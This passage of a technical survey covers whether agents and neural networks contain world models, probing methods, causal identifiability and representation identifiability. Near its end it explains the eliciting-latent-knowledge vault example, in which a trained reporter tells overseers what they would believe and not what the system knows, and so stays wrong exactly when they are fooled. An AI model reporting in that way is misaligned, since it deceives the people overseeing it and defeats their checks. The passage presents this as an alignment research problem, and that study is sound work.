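The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens on 30% of attempts. An investigator gives it a goal with two alternatives. The robot can press a red button and then succeed if the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A perfect robot presses blue for every k up to 29 and red from 30 upward, so the investigator can infer the 30% from where it switches, without looking inside the robot. Since the probabilities can be worked out from the choices, whatever produces the choices must contain that information.

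Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered probabilities was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance reveals no useful limits on the probabilities if an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action.

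The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was trained, so it would cover a language model that met the standard. It doesn't show that training on text, or on anything else, will produce such an agent. The standard is also very hard to meet outside a simulation, since the real world changes and nobody sees its full state.

Even a qualifying agent can have large gaps in what it has learned. When δ is 0.1 and goals have 101 steps, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that event. Richens and colleagues stress that the agent need not use the recovered model to plan. It may also not have learned which of two variables causes the other when they change together within one step, because processes like A and B can give the same transition probabilities.

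Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. Random choice makes the recovered model less accurate. δ must also be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. The extension to hidden states works only because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can perform perfectly without learning the hidden part of the process.

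## The view that a simplified internal copy of the process is enough

The agents in these theorems must contain the probability that a door opens, but they need not contain anything about its hinges. On a widely held middle view, such omissions don't matter. A system can model a process with a simplified internal copy, as long as the copy preserves the relevant structure. A map of the London Underground gets distances and directions wrong, but passengers can plan journeys with it because it shows the stations in the right order. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that human minds build "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. Li and colleagues have turned the idea into a definition for neural networks.

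### Two routes to one image

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. A camera is the observation function, α, which turns the state of the room into the network's input. The network turns this input into motor commands. Li and colleagues split the network at an inner layer, so that the function f₁ maps the input to the layer's activity and f₂ maps that activity to the commands.

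The proposed world model, M, is the robot's position on a floor plan. A function φ takes the real room directly to a position on the plan, and a function g reads a position off the inner layer. The layer contains the model if, for every state w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

The left side goes directly from the room to the plan, and the right side goes through the camera and the network. If the robot is two metres from the door, the position g outputs must also be two metres from the door. Approximate agreement is enough, since real networks are never exact.

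The equation is trivial if the functions are unrestricted, because one could pick any g and define φ to match its output. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. A common choice for g is linear functions, which are weighted sums of the neurons' activities. Restricting φ is harder because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li and colleagues suggest allowing functions that people can understand, and admit that this class is vague.

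This definition of a world model concerns only what is inside the network. Other researchers define a world model by a system's outputs, or by how it adapts to new tasks.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that the activity of a single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best systems of the time did.

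In Li and colleagues' terms, the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, and the observation function is the writing and collecting of reviews. M is the reviewer's sentiment. The function g reads the activity of one neuron, which is about as simple as a function can be. People supply φ by labeling each review as positive or negative.

The weakness in this last step is that φ is supposed to start from the world, but a labeller sees only the review. If a reviewer writes a sarcastic compliment and both the labeller and the neuron classify it as positive, the two routes agree on the wrong sentiment. The evidence therefore supports only a model of how reviews read, which usually matches how their writers felt.

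### When a model is learned, emergent and causal

A network can satisfy the equation trivially, so Li and colleagues call a model *learned* only if no comparably simple function of the input already gives M.

Suppose a network receives a series of a pendulum's angles, and researchers find the pendulum's speed represented inside it. The data never include the speed, but subtracting one angle from the next and dividing by the time between them gives roughly the same number, so the network may not have discovered much. The mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that if n quantities determine the state of a system, then 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity normally contain a complete, though distorted, image of that state.

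The machine that writes 0 for heads and 11 for tails is a less obvious case. To find out whether it is halfway through a pair, take the latest symbol, subtract the one before it, add the one before that, and so on back to the start. After 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 this gives

1 − 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 1

The two 1s in a finished pair always cancel, so the sum is 0 after a finished toss and 1 halfway through a pair. The sum is a linear function of the input, so if linear functions are the ones allowed, a network that tracked the machine's state perfectly would not have a learned model of it.

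The model would also not be *emergent*, which requires that no comparably simple function of the output gives M. An accurate network gives the next 1 a different probability in each state, so its output reveals the state. The state can therefore be recovered perfectly even when both conditions fail. The conditions measure how much the network has added to its data and its task. The sentiment neuron does better on them, because the next character of a review reveals hardly anything about the writer's mood.

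An internal model is *causal* if the network uses it. An inner layer could hold a perfect model in neurons that the later layers ignore. Radford and colleagues checked for this by fixing the sentiment neuron at 0 or 1 while the network wrote reviews. The network wrote negative text at 0 and positive text at 1. Li and colleagues describe the causal requirement as a second pair of routes that must agree. Both run from the inner layer to some aspect of the output, here its tone, but one goes through the rest of the network and the other goes through M directly to the tone. In 2019, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider the results unclear.

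A causal model is *complete* if it determines the entire output. The sentiment neuron is far from complete, since a reviewer's mood rarely determines the next letter. Li and colleagues think a complete model may be possible in a small network that does clock arithmetic, but unlikely in ChatGPT. They speculate that general-purpose systems contain at most *local* models, which work for only some kinds of input. Even on those inputs, a network may combine the model with unrelated rules of thumb.

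### How word counts come to contain geography

The "learned" condition matters for claims that language models contain maps, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain some geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Let r be how often two words occur near each other, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. The score

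2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

is then positive for words that attract each other and negative for words that avoid each other. Methods such as word2vec give every word a vector, a fixed list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two words' vectors together number by number and adding up the results comes close to their score.

As an invented example, suppose four towns lie to the north, east, south and west of a round lake, and people tend to mention nearby towns together. Each town's name recurs near itself three times as often as chance, near its two neighbours exactly as often as chance, and near the town across the lake a third as often. The scores are then 1, 0 and −1. These vectors reproduce them exactly:

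| Town | Vector |
|---|---|
| North | (0, 1) |
| East | (1, 0) |
| South | (0, −1) |
| West | (−1, 0) |

For example, the score for north and south is 0 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1. The vectors form a map of the lake when plotted on paper. Any other pairs of numbers with the same scores form the same map, rotated or reflected, and a linear function can align it with the compass.

Karkada and colleagues prove similar results for larger sets of words whose scores depend only on the distance between the things they name. For example, the months form a circle. The circle remained even when the researchers deleted from Wikipedia's statistics all the counts of one month occurring near another, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also go with particular times of year.

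Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much geography such vectors contain, using almost 40,000 real places. Linear functions of the averaged vectors of the words in a place's name accounted for roughly half the variation in latitude and longitude among places held back from fitting. Linear functions of the activity inside Llama-2, a language model from 2023, accounted for nearly 90%. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location of the correct country would account for at least 96% of the variation. The clues in the word vectors were often indirect, with names of eastern places closer to British spellings such as "centred" and names of western places closer to American universities.

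The language model was still much more precise. For places where the two could be compared directly, half its estimates were within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 3,480 km for one set of word vectors. Barenholtz concludes that reading a property off a network can't by itself distinguish a model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack world models.

The two may be less opposed than this suggests. The vectors in the lake example form a map because the distances between towns affect what people write. By Li and colleagues' basic definition, the table of word counts itself contains a model of the lake. Although a network shouldn't be credited with discovering that map, the map is still related to the lake.

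### Structural realism and real patterns

Some philosophers of science hold a similar position about theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) traces its current form to John Worrall, who in 1989 discussed two nineteenth-century theories of light. Augustin Fresnel described light as vibrations in an elastic solid, the ether, that filled all space. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the ether with an electromagnetic field, which is a different kind of thing, but kept much of the mathematical structure. Worrall concluded that we should believe successful theories' claims about structure but not their claims about the nature of things. On this view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because much of its structure was right, even though the ether does not exist.

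In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks when a pattern in data is real. His main example is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many exceptions. An efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. At 50%, the bars are gone and the list takes all 900. For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data has some description shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone can find it.

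This resembles Rissanen's standard for models, but Dennett also allows a description to discard detail. Someone who doesn't care which dots are wrong can report bars with 25% noise. The observer chooses to keep the bars and drop the noise, although the pattern itself doesn't depend on the observer. Similarly, a floor plan omits the curtains because a vacuum cleaner doesn't need them.

Both ideas support the claim that an incomplete image can be accurate. But Dennett's criterion concerns patterns in data, so it can't distinguish processes A and B, which produce the same data with opposite causes.

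### The triviality objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty with this view in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued that science can discover only the structure of the unobserved causes of our perceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newman replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things has any structure you like.

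Suppose a theory's only claim about unobserved things is that some relation links three of them in a chain, the first to the second and the second to the third. A spoon, the moon and a sock have exactly this structure if we define the relation to hold between the spoon and the moon, between the moon and the sock, and between nothing else. Unless the theory also specifies the relation, it adds nothing to its observable consequences except that at least three things exist.

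The same trick works on a network that responds to each of a thousand cities with a different pattern of activity. A researcher can pair each pattern with its city's coordinates in a list and use the list as g. Both routes then agree perfectly, even if the patterns are random and all the geographic information is in the list.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions don't rule this out if the maps between the network's internal activity and an algorithm's variables are unrestricted, even though interventions test what the network does with that activity. The paper examines causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network carries out a given algorithm. A researcher translates the activity of an inner layer into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable's value with its value from another input, translates the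 result back into activity and lets the network finish. If the network's answer keeps matching the algorithm's, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task, given the right translation between them. They assume that different inputs always produce different activity, that every answer can be produced from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. The translation can then identify the inputs from the activity, compute the right answer itself, and set the activity to whatever makes the network output that answer.

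The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, the network has to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, untrained language models matched the algorithm on 100% of interventions. These models did not contain the algorithm, so the match must have come from the translation.

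### Who decides what is simple

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, as Li and colleagues do. Some experimental evidence supports this. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model, and during training it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. They found this suggestive but could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps.

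A better reason comes from counting bits. Recording a city's position to within a square of 100 km by 100 km takes about 16 bits. A linear function that reads latitude and longitude off 300 neurons needs 600 weights, or 9,600 bits at 16 bits each, however many cities there are. If it locates 40,000 cities that accurately, it replaces a list of 640,000 bits, so most of the geographic information must come from the network. If it locates only 100, a list would take just 1,600 bits, and the success means very little. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a similar test for Dennett's patterns. According to a summary by Geometry Matters, the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real it is likely to be.

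Researchers can test the map on cases they did not use to fit it, because a map that is only a list of cities would have no entry for a new one. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

Simplicity is still not entirely objective, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and whether a map is linear depends on how one describes the image. On the circle of months, a linear function of the two coordinates rises for half the year and falls for the other half, so it can't give the numbers 1 to 12 in order. A researcher who looked for month numbers with linear functions would get poor results, even though linear functions would recover positions on the circle exactly from the same network. Allowing only linear maps can therefore miss structure that is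 there.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has a single true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and the most useful description of a network likewise depends on the purpose, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Letting researchers choose a description to suit their purpose is sensible, and it doesn't make the results arbitrary. They choose the simplified copy to look for and the maps to permit, but have no say in whether a linear function fitted to some cities will correctly locate the others.

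## Whether the data can single out one process

Allowing only simple maps can stop researchers from attributing structure that a network doesn't have. Whether the training data were enough to determine the structure is a separate question that depends on which other processes would have produced the same data.

### What identifiability means

Suppose an investigator has a list of candidate processes, and let P(θ) stand for the distribution of data that candidate θ produces. The process is identifiable if no two candidates share a distribution:

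P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) only if θ₁ = θ₂

For a single feature of the process, ψ, the condition is weaker, because candidates with the same distribution only have to agree about that feature:

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) only if ψ(θ₁) = ψ(θ₂)

For example, suppose a scale records the combined weight of two parcels as 10 kg. The total is identifiable, but the weight of the first parcel is only *partially identified*. It must lie between 0 and 10 kg, because weights can't be negative. Weighing the parcels together a million times would give a more precise total but wouldn't narrow this range. An investigator who assumes that the parcels are equally heavy can conclude that the first weighs 5 kg. This assumption rules out every other possible weight, but no reading from the scale could show that it was wrong.

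### Supply and demand

Economists ran into this problem early, because the records of a market contain only the prices and quantities at which supply and demand meet. Suppose that the quantity Q and the price P satisfy

demand: Q = 10 − P + u

supply: Q = 2 + P + v

Here u and v are shocks, such as a heat wave or a bad harvest. They are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Solving the two equations gives

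P = 4 + (u − v)/2

Q = 6 + (u + v)/2

The covariance of P and Q is a quarter of the difference between the variances of u and v, which is zero. Regressing quantity on price therefore gives a slope of 0, although the demand curve has a slope of −1 and the supply curve a slope of 1. If demand shocks varied much more than supply shocks, the observations would nearly trace out the supply curve, but the investigator cannot observe either kind of shock.

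A different market produces the same records. Its demand curve is Q = 14 − 2P + u, with a shock variance of 2.5, and its supply curve is Q = 4 + 0.5P + v, with a shock variance of 0.625. If a government charged sellers a tax of 2 per unit, the average price in the original market would rise from 4 to 5 and the average quantity would fall from 6 to 5. In the rival market, the price would rise only to 4.4 and the quantity would fall to 5.2. The product of the two slopes is −1 in both markets. As long as the shocks are independent, this product is identifiable, even though neither slope is.

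Now suppose the investigator also has records of a production cost, C, that shifts only supply:

supply: Q = 2 + P − C + v

When C rises by 1, the price rises by 0.5 on average and the quantity falls by 0.5. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1, the slope of the demand curve. The method works because changes in cost move the supply curve along a demand curve that stays where it is. The product of the slopes then gives the supply slope.

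Economists call C an instrumental variable, and using it requires assuming that it doesn't affect demand directly. That assumption could fail if C is the price of fuel, because expensive fuel may also leave customers with less to spend. Suppose each unit of C directly lowers demand by 0.2. The price then rises by 0.4 and the quantity falls by 0.6, so the investigator estimates a demand slope of −1.5. The investigator could not detect the mistake from the records of price, quantity and cost.

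### Graphs that imply the same independences

With more variables, investigators often summarize a process as a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it acts on directly. Three of the possible graphs for X, Y and Z are

X → Y → Z

X ← Y ← Z

X ← Y → Z

In all three graphs, X and Z are usually related overall but independent among cases with the same value of Y. Each graph can produce every distribution that the others can. But an intervention that sets Y from outside affects only Z in the top graph, only X in the middle one, and both in the bottom one.

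In the graph X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent overall but become related among cases with the same Y, as dead batteries and broken starters do among cars that won't start. An investigator who finds this pattern can work out the direction of both arrows without an experiment. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and agree on every case where two unlinked variables both point to a third. The 25 loop-free graphs for three variables fall into 11 groups by this rule, and independences alone can at most show which group the true graph belongs to.

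Even this much requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out independence caused by effects cancelling out. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure by 5 points directly but lowers it by 5 points through weight loss. The drug and blood pressure would be unrelated in the data, and an investigator would wrongly leave out an arrow. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) mentions a well-known result that, for a given graph, such exact cancellations have probability zero if the effect strengths come from any smooth distribution. This makes accidental cancellation less of a worry, but some systems are designed to cancel effects. A good thermostat adjusts the heating to cancel the effect of the weather on the room, so the outdoor temperature may be almost unrelated to the indoor temperature.

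### Mixtures of hidden factors

The variables in these graphs all appear in the data, but a network that learns from photographs gets only pixels. The factors behind the pixels, such as the position of an object and the brightness of a lamp, are hidden.

Recovering hidden factors is possible in some simple cases. If two microphones record two independent voices, and each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, a method called independent component analysis can separate them. The method requires that at most one of the voices be normally distributed, and it can't determine their order or original loudness. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence generally isn't enough to recover the voices if the mixture can take any nonlinear form.

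Two standard normal factors illustrate the difficulty. If a and b are independent, then so are

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

and both of these are standard normal as well. Suppose a is the lamp's brightness and b the object's position, both on suitable scales. Any process that turns a and b into photographs can be rewritten as one that turns the new pair into the same photographs. In the rewritten process, changing either factor alters both the brightness and the position. The photographs can't show which description matches the real lamp and object.

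Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this does not require normal distributions. Any two or more independent factors that have a probability density have infinitely many such rewritings in which every new factor depends on every old one. One way to construct them is to convert each factor to a normal one, rotate as above, and convert back.

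They also trained more than 12,000 models to see how much this matters in practice. The models used six methods that were supposed to separate hidden factors, on seven sets of images generated from known factors. Each model's random starting point and settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method. They also found no dependable way to tell, without the true values of the factors, which models had separated them well.

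Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done with real images. These may have structure that a learner could exploit if it had a suitable inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. But the bias has to match the process that made the images, and the images alone can't establish that it does.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

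A similar, very general result holds for causal questions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers. *Associational* questions are about what people would observe, such as how often patients who take a drug survive. *Interventional* questions are about what would happen if somebody acted, such as by giving everyone the drug. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it.

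In an invented example, the survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who didn't. Yet 25% of all patients would survive if everybody took the drug and 40% would if nobody did, so it lowers survival by 15 points on average. The treated patients survived more often because the doctors were good at choosing patients whom the drug would help. About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

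The causal hierarchy theorem concerns whether the answers in one layer determine the answers in the layer above. Observations determine the answers to all interventional questions only if every causal model that matches the observations also implies the same effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the set of processes for which observations are enough has measure zero, so a process drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost certainly not be in it. They connect the result to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out".

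Observations can still narrow the possibilities under the theorem. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 70% of them recover, compared with 40% of the others. If everyone took it, the patients who already do would still recover at 70%, but the rate for the rest could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate would be between 35% and 85%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 20% and 70% if nobody took the drug. The drug's average effect could therefore be anything from −35 to +65 percentage points. When treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions we can't tell from the data whether a drug helps or harms.

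Experimental data can also fit more than one process. Suppose half of all patients recover if and only if they take a drug, and the other half recover if and only if they don't. A trial would show a 50% recovery rate both with and without the drug. It would show the same rates if the drug did nothing and half the patients recovered by luck. A model could therefore achieve causal recovery, correctly predicting the recovery rate under every intervention on this drug, and still be completely wrong about what the drug does to individual patients.

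Ibeling and Icard use a similar example and prove that this gap, too, almost always exists. They also show that any assumption strong enough to close it in general must itself be statistically unverifiable. Knowing the order in which the variables take their values doesn't help. This result makes precise part of Freedman's complaint that data can't validate the assumptions behind causal claims.

### What restores identification

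Investigators do identify causes, but Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that this requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations, such as that the cost variable doesn't affect demand directly.

When noise isn't normal, the data can show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + noise, where the noise is also −1 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of X. Y is then −2, 0 or 2. Regressing X on Y, to reverse the process, gives X = 0.5Y plus a remainder. The remainder is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, and −1 or 1 when Y is 0. Because it depends on Y, it can't be independent noise, so a reversed model with independent noise doesn't fit. Ibeling and Icard report the more general result that observations are enough to identify the whole causal model if all relations are linear, the noise terms are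 independent and none of them is normal.

The data don't prove that the process has this form. Exactly the same pairs could come from a process in which Y causes X. That process would produce Y first, then set X to half of Y when Y is 2 or −2 and choose X by a coin toss when Y is 0. We can rule it out only by assuming that the noise is independent of the cause and simply added to the cause's effect.

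Records from several environments can also help distinguish the processes. Suppose process A, in which Y is 0.6X plus noise, operates in two cities, and the variance of X is 1 in one and 4 in the other. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.6 in both cities, while regressing X on Y gives 0.6 in the first and about 1.15 in the second. The stable slope of Y on X suggests that X is the cause. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea, which is close to Haavelmo's notion of autonomy, into a method for finding causes. The method assumes that the mechanism for Y is the same in every environment. Process B could account for both cities if the way Y arises and the way X depends on Y both changed by just the right amounts.

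Interventions are the most direct remedy, since setting X and watching Y distinguishes A from B. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved in 2006 that n − 1 experiments, each randomizing a single variable, are enough to find the whole causal graph of n > 2 variables. The proof assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. An experimenter must also assume that the intervention changes only its target. For example, patients who know they are getting a new drug may rest more, and the trial would then measure the combined effect of the drug and the extra rest.

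The choice of intervention also matters, because models that agree on the observations may agree on many interventions too. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures how far an intervention must move from what has been observed before such models disagree.

### What equally good language models have in common

Identifiability theory also has something to say about what is inside a trained network. The last step of a typical language model has the same form whatever comes before it. The network turns the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers, f(x), and holds another list of M numbers, g(y), for every token y. Writing f(x)·g(y) for the sum of the products of matching numbers, the model's probability for the next token is

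p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form have the same M and give the same probabilities, then under one further condition an invertible linear map turns one model's f(x) into the other's. The same map works for every text.

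The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. M pairs of tokens give M linear equations, which have a unique solution for f(x) if the differences between the tokens' lists point in M independent directions. This further condition is called diversity. It is easy to satisfy because a language model usually has many more tokens than M, and GPT-2 has about 50,000.

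Suppose M is 2 and the two logarithms for some text are 1 and 2. If model A's token differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its f(x) must be (1, 2). If model B's are (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), its f(x) must be (0.5, 4). For every text, the first number in B's f(x) is half the first number in A's, and the second is double.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to models with different values of M and drop the diversity condition. The linear map then links only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions, and the rest can differ without limit. They use this to work out which properties models with the same predictions must share. For example, suppose a linear function of one model's f(x) gives the answer the model would produce if someone added "Is the text written in English?" Under suitable conditions, such a function then exists for every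 model with the same predictions.

Equally good models need not share other regularities. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", but the theorem guarantees this only within the part of the representations that affects predictions. Researchers still keep finding such parallels when they plot whole representations. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training method may make some of these equally good models more likely to be learned than others.

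The equations in these theorems show that f(x) can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so under the diversity condition the last layer re-encodes the model's predictions. If two processes would produce the same text, we can't tell from this layer which of them did. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that agreement between two learned representations is different from agreement between a learned representation and the true hidden factors.

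### Concept probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect the representation to hidden factors. They assume that a set of concepts, c, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the text so far and the next token. Their theorem says that, under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x)] + b

The brackets contain the logarithm of the probability of each possible combination of concepts, given the text. A is a fixed table of weights, and b is a fixed list of numbers.

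Besides diversity, the approximation requires that the text and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The tokens used in the proof must also differ only slightly in what they imply about the concepts. The setup makes a demanding assumption, though Liu and colleagues call their conditions mild, that the text so far can influence the next token only through the concepts. After "San", the next token depends on the exact word as well as the topic, so the concepts would have to include details of wording that few people would call concepts.

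The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone could read all the probabilities off the network. With 27 yes-or-no concepts there are about 134 million combinations, while f(x) has at most thousands of numbers, so it can only be a compressed summary of the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. They used pairs of inputs that differed in just one of 27 concepts. For each concept, they calculated the difference between the representations of the paired inputs and trained a linear classifier to tell those representations apart. As predicted, each classifier aligned with the difference for its own concept and much less with the differences for other concepts. The alignment with its own concept is weak evidence, because they trained the classifier on the same pairs they used to calculate the difference. The lower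 alignment with other concepts is more informative, since it suggests that the models represent these concepts in fairly separate directions.

### What happens when predictions are only nearly equal

Two real models never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that the conclusion of the theorem about linear maps can be far from true when two models' predictions are only nearly equal.

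The cause is the logarithm in the proof. Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.9998, 0.00015 and 0.00005, and another swaps the two small ones. The divergence between the models is about 0.00016 bits, so their losses are almost the same. But the logarithm of the ratio between the two unlikely tokens' probabilities changes from 1.58 to −1.58 bits, and the representation depends on such ratios as much as on the likely token.

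Nielsen and colleagues used this to construct pairs of models that arrange their representations in different orders. As they made the models more confident, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of similarity that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001. Making the models more confident can shrink the divergence as far as one likes, so almost perfect training doesn't guarantee that two models represent things alike.

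They found a related effect in networks trained to classify small photographs. One network placed its representations of trucks between those of cars and ships, while another placed them between those of cars and horses. Their losses on new photographs were 1.19 and 1.18. This is good evidence that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but the two networks' distributions were not nearly equal, since the divergence between them was about 1.1. Each representation also consisted of only two numbers, which leaves few ways to arrange ten kinds of object.

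Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance between distributions, which uses logarithms of probabilities so that differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens count. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. With M at 1,000, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. Even the photograph networks, with M at 2, were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. In simulations, wider networks were closer together by this measure and had more similar representations.

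Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines a form of identifiability that tolerates small errors and finds that it holds in existing pretrained models. Independent component analysis can then remove most of the remaining linear ambiguity. Representations may therefore be much more alike in practice than in the worst case, but the training loss does not guarantee this.

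### Hidden variables in a wrong model

Identifiability matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because intentions and preferences are hidden variables. A developer might want a system to infer people's values from their behaviour. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why a model that predicts behaviour well can still get the values wrong.

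In Steinhardt's example, a model predicts which drinks people buy from a hidden quantity that its designers call utility. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose the shop also stays open later in summer. The model may then attribute the preference for cold drinks to late opening, which will improve its predictions as long as the shop keeps the same seasonal hours. If the shop opened late in January, the model would predict too many sales of iced tea. The model might instead treat people's choices as more random than they are. In either case, the utility in the model doesn't match what people want.

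More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because the model can't represent the true process. Steinhardt writes that if a model can represent the true process, fitting it to the data recovers the right hidden variable, subject to some technical conditions. Those conditions must include identifiability, since the data couldn't determine the lamp's brightness or the object's position even though the true process was among the candidates.

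As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in a wide range of situations that could arise, including interventions. The model then has to be right about any aspect of a person's values that would affect their choices in one of these situations. This standard is sensible and resembles the use of several environments to find causes. Steinhardt admits that how to train a model to meet it is less clear, since nobody has data from situations that haven't occurred.

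### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a system's hidden variables described the world correctly, people would still need a way to find out what they are. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called this problem eliciting latent knowledge and illustrated it with a thought experiment about a vault.

An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To do this well, it keeps track of what is happening in the vault. Its developers train a second model, the reporter, to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch recordings and supply the correct answers for training. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the system's internal activity might reflect the theft, but a person watching the recording would believe the diamond was safe.

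Two different reporters fit the training answers. One translates the system's information about the diamond into words, and the other reports what a person who saw the recording would believe. If the training set contains only recordings that people judge correctly, both give the right answer every time, so in the terms of identifiability theory they are equivalent on the training data. They disagree only when people are fooled, which is when the developers most need an honest report.

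Mistakes in the training answers make things worse, because training for accuracy can then favour the wrong reporter. Suppose people judge 10,000 recordings and a trick fools them in 50. The honest reporter's answers will differ from theirs in those 50, while the reporter that predicts people's beliefs can match all 10,000.

Developers could stage thefts that the camera misses, use a hidden scale under the diamond to determine whether it is still there, and add these cases to the training set. This would rule out a reporter that predicts the beliefs of people who have seen only the camera's recording. But a reporter that predicts the beliefs of people who have also read the scale would pass, and it would still give the wrong answer if a thief fooled both the camera and the scale.

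## Which of the equally accurate models training selects

A network that reports honestly and one that predicts what humans believe can both fit the same training answers, but training produces only one network. When several models fit the data equally well, the learning method determines which one results. The result can depend on the network's design, how developers encode the data, and even the random starting weights.

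### Networks that differ only in a random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics, in which infected people pass on a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, while almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

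β − 1/D

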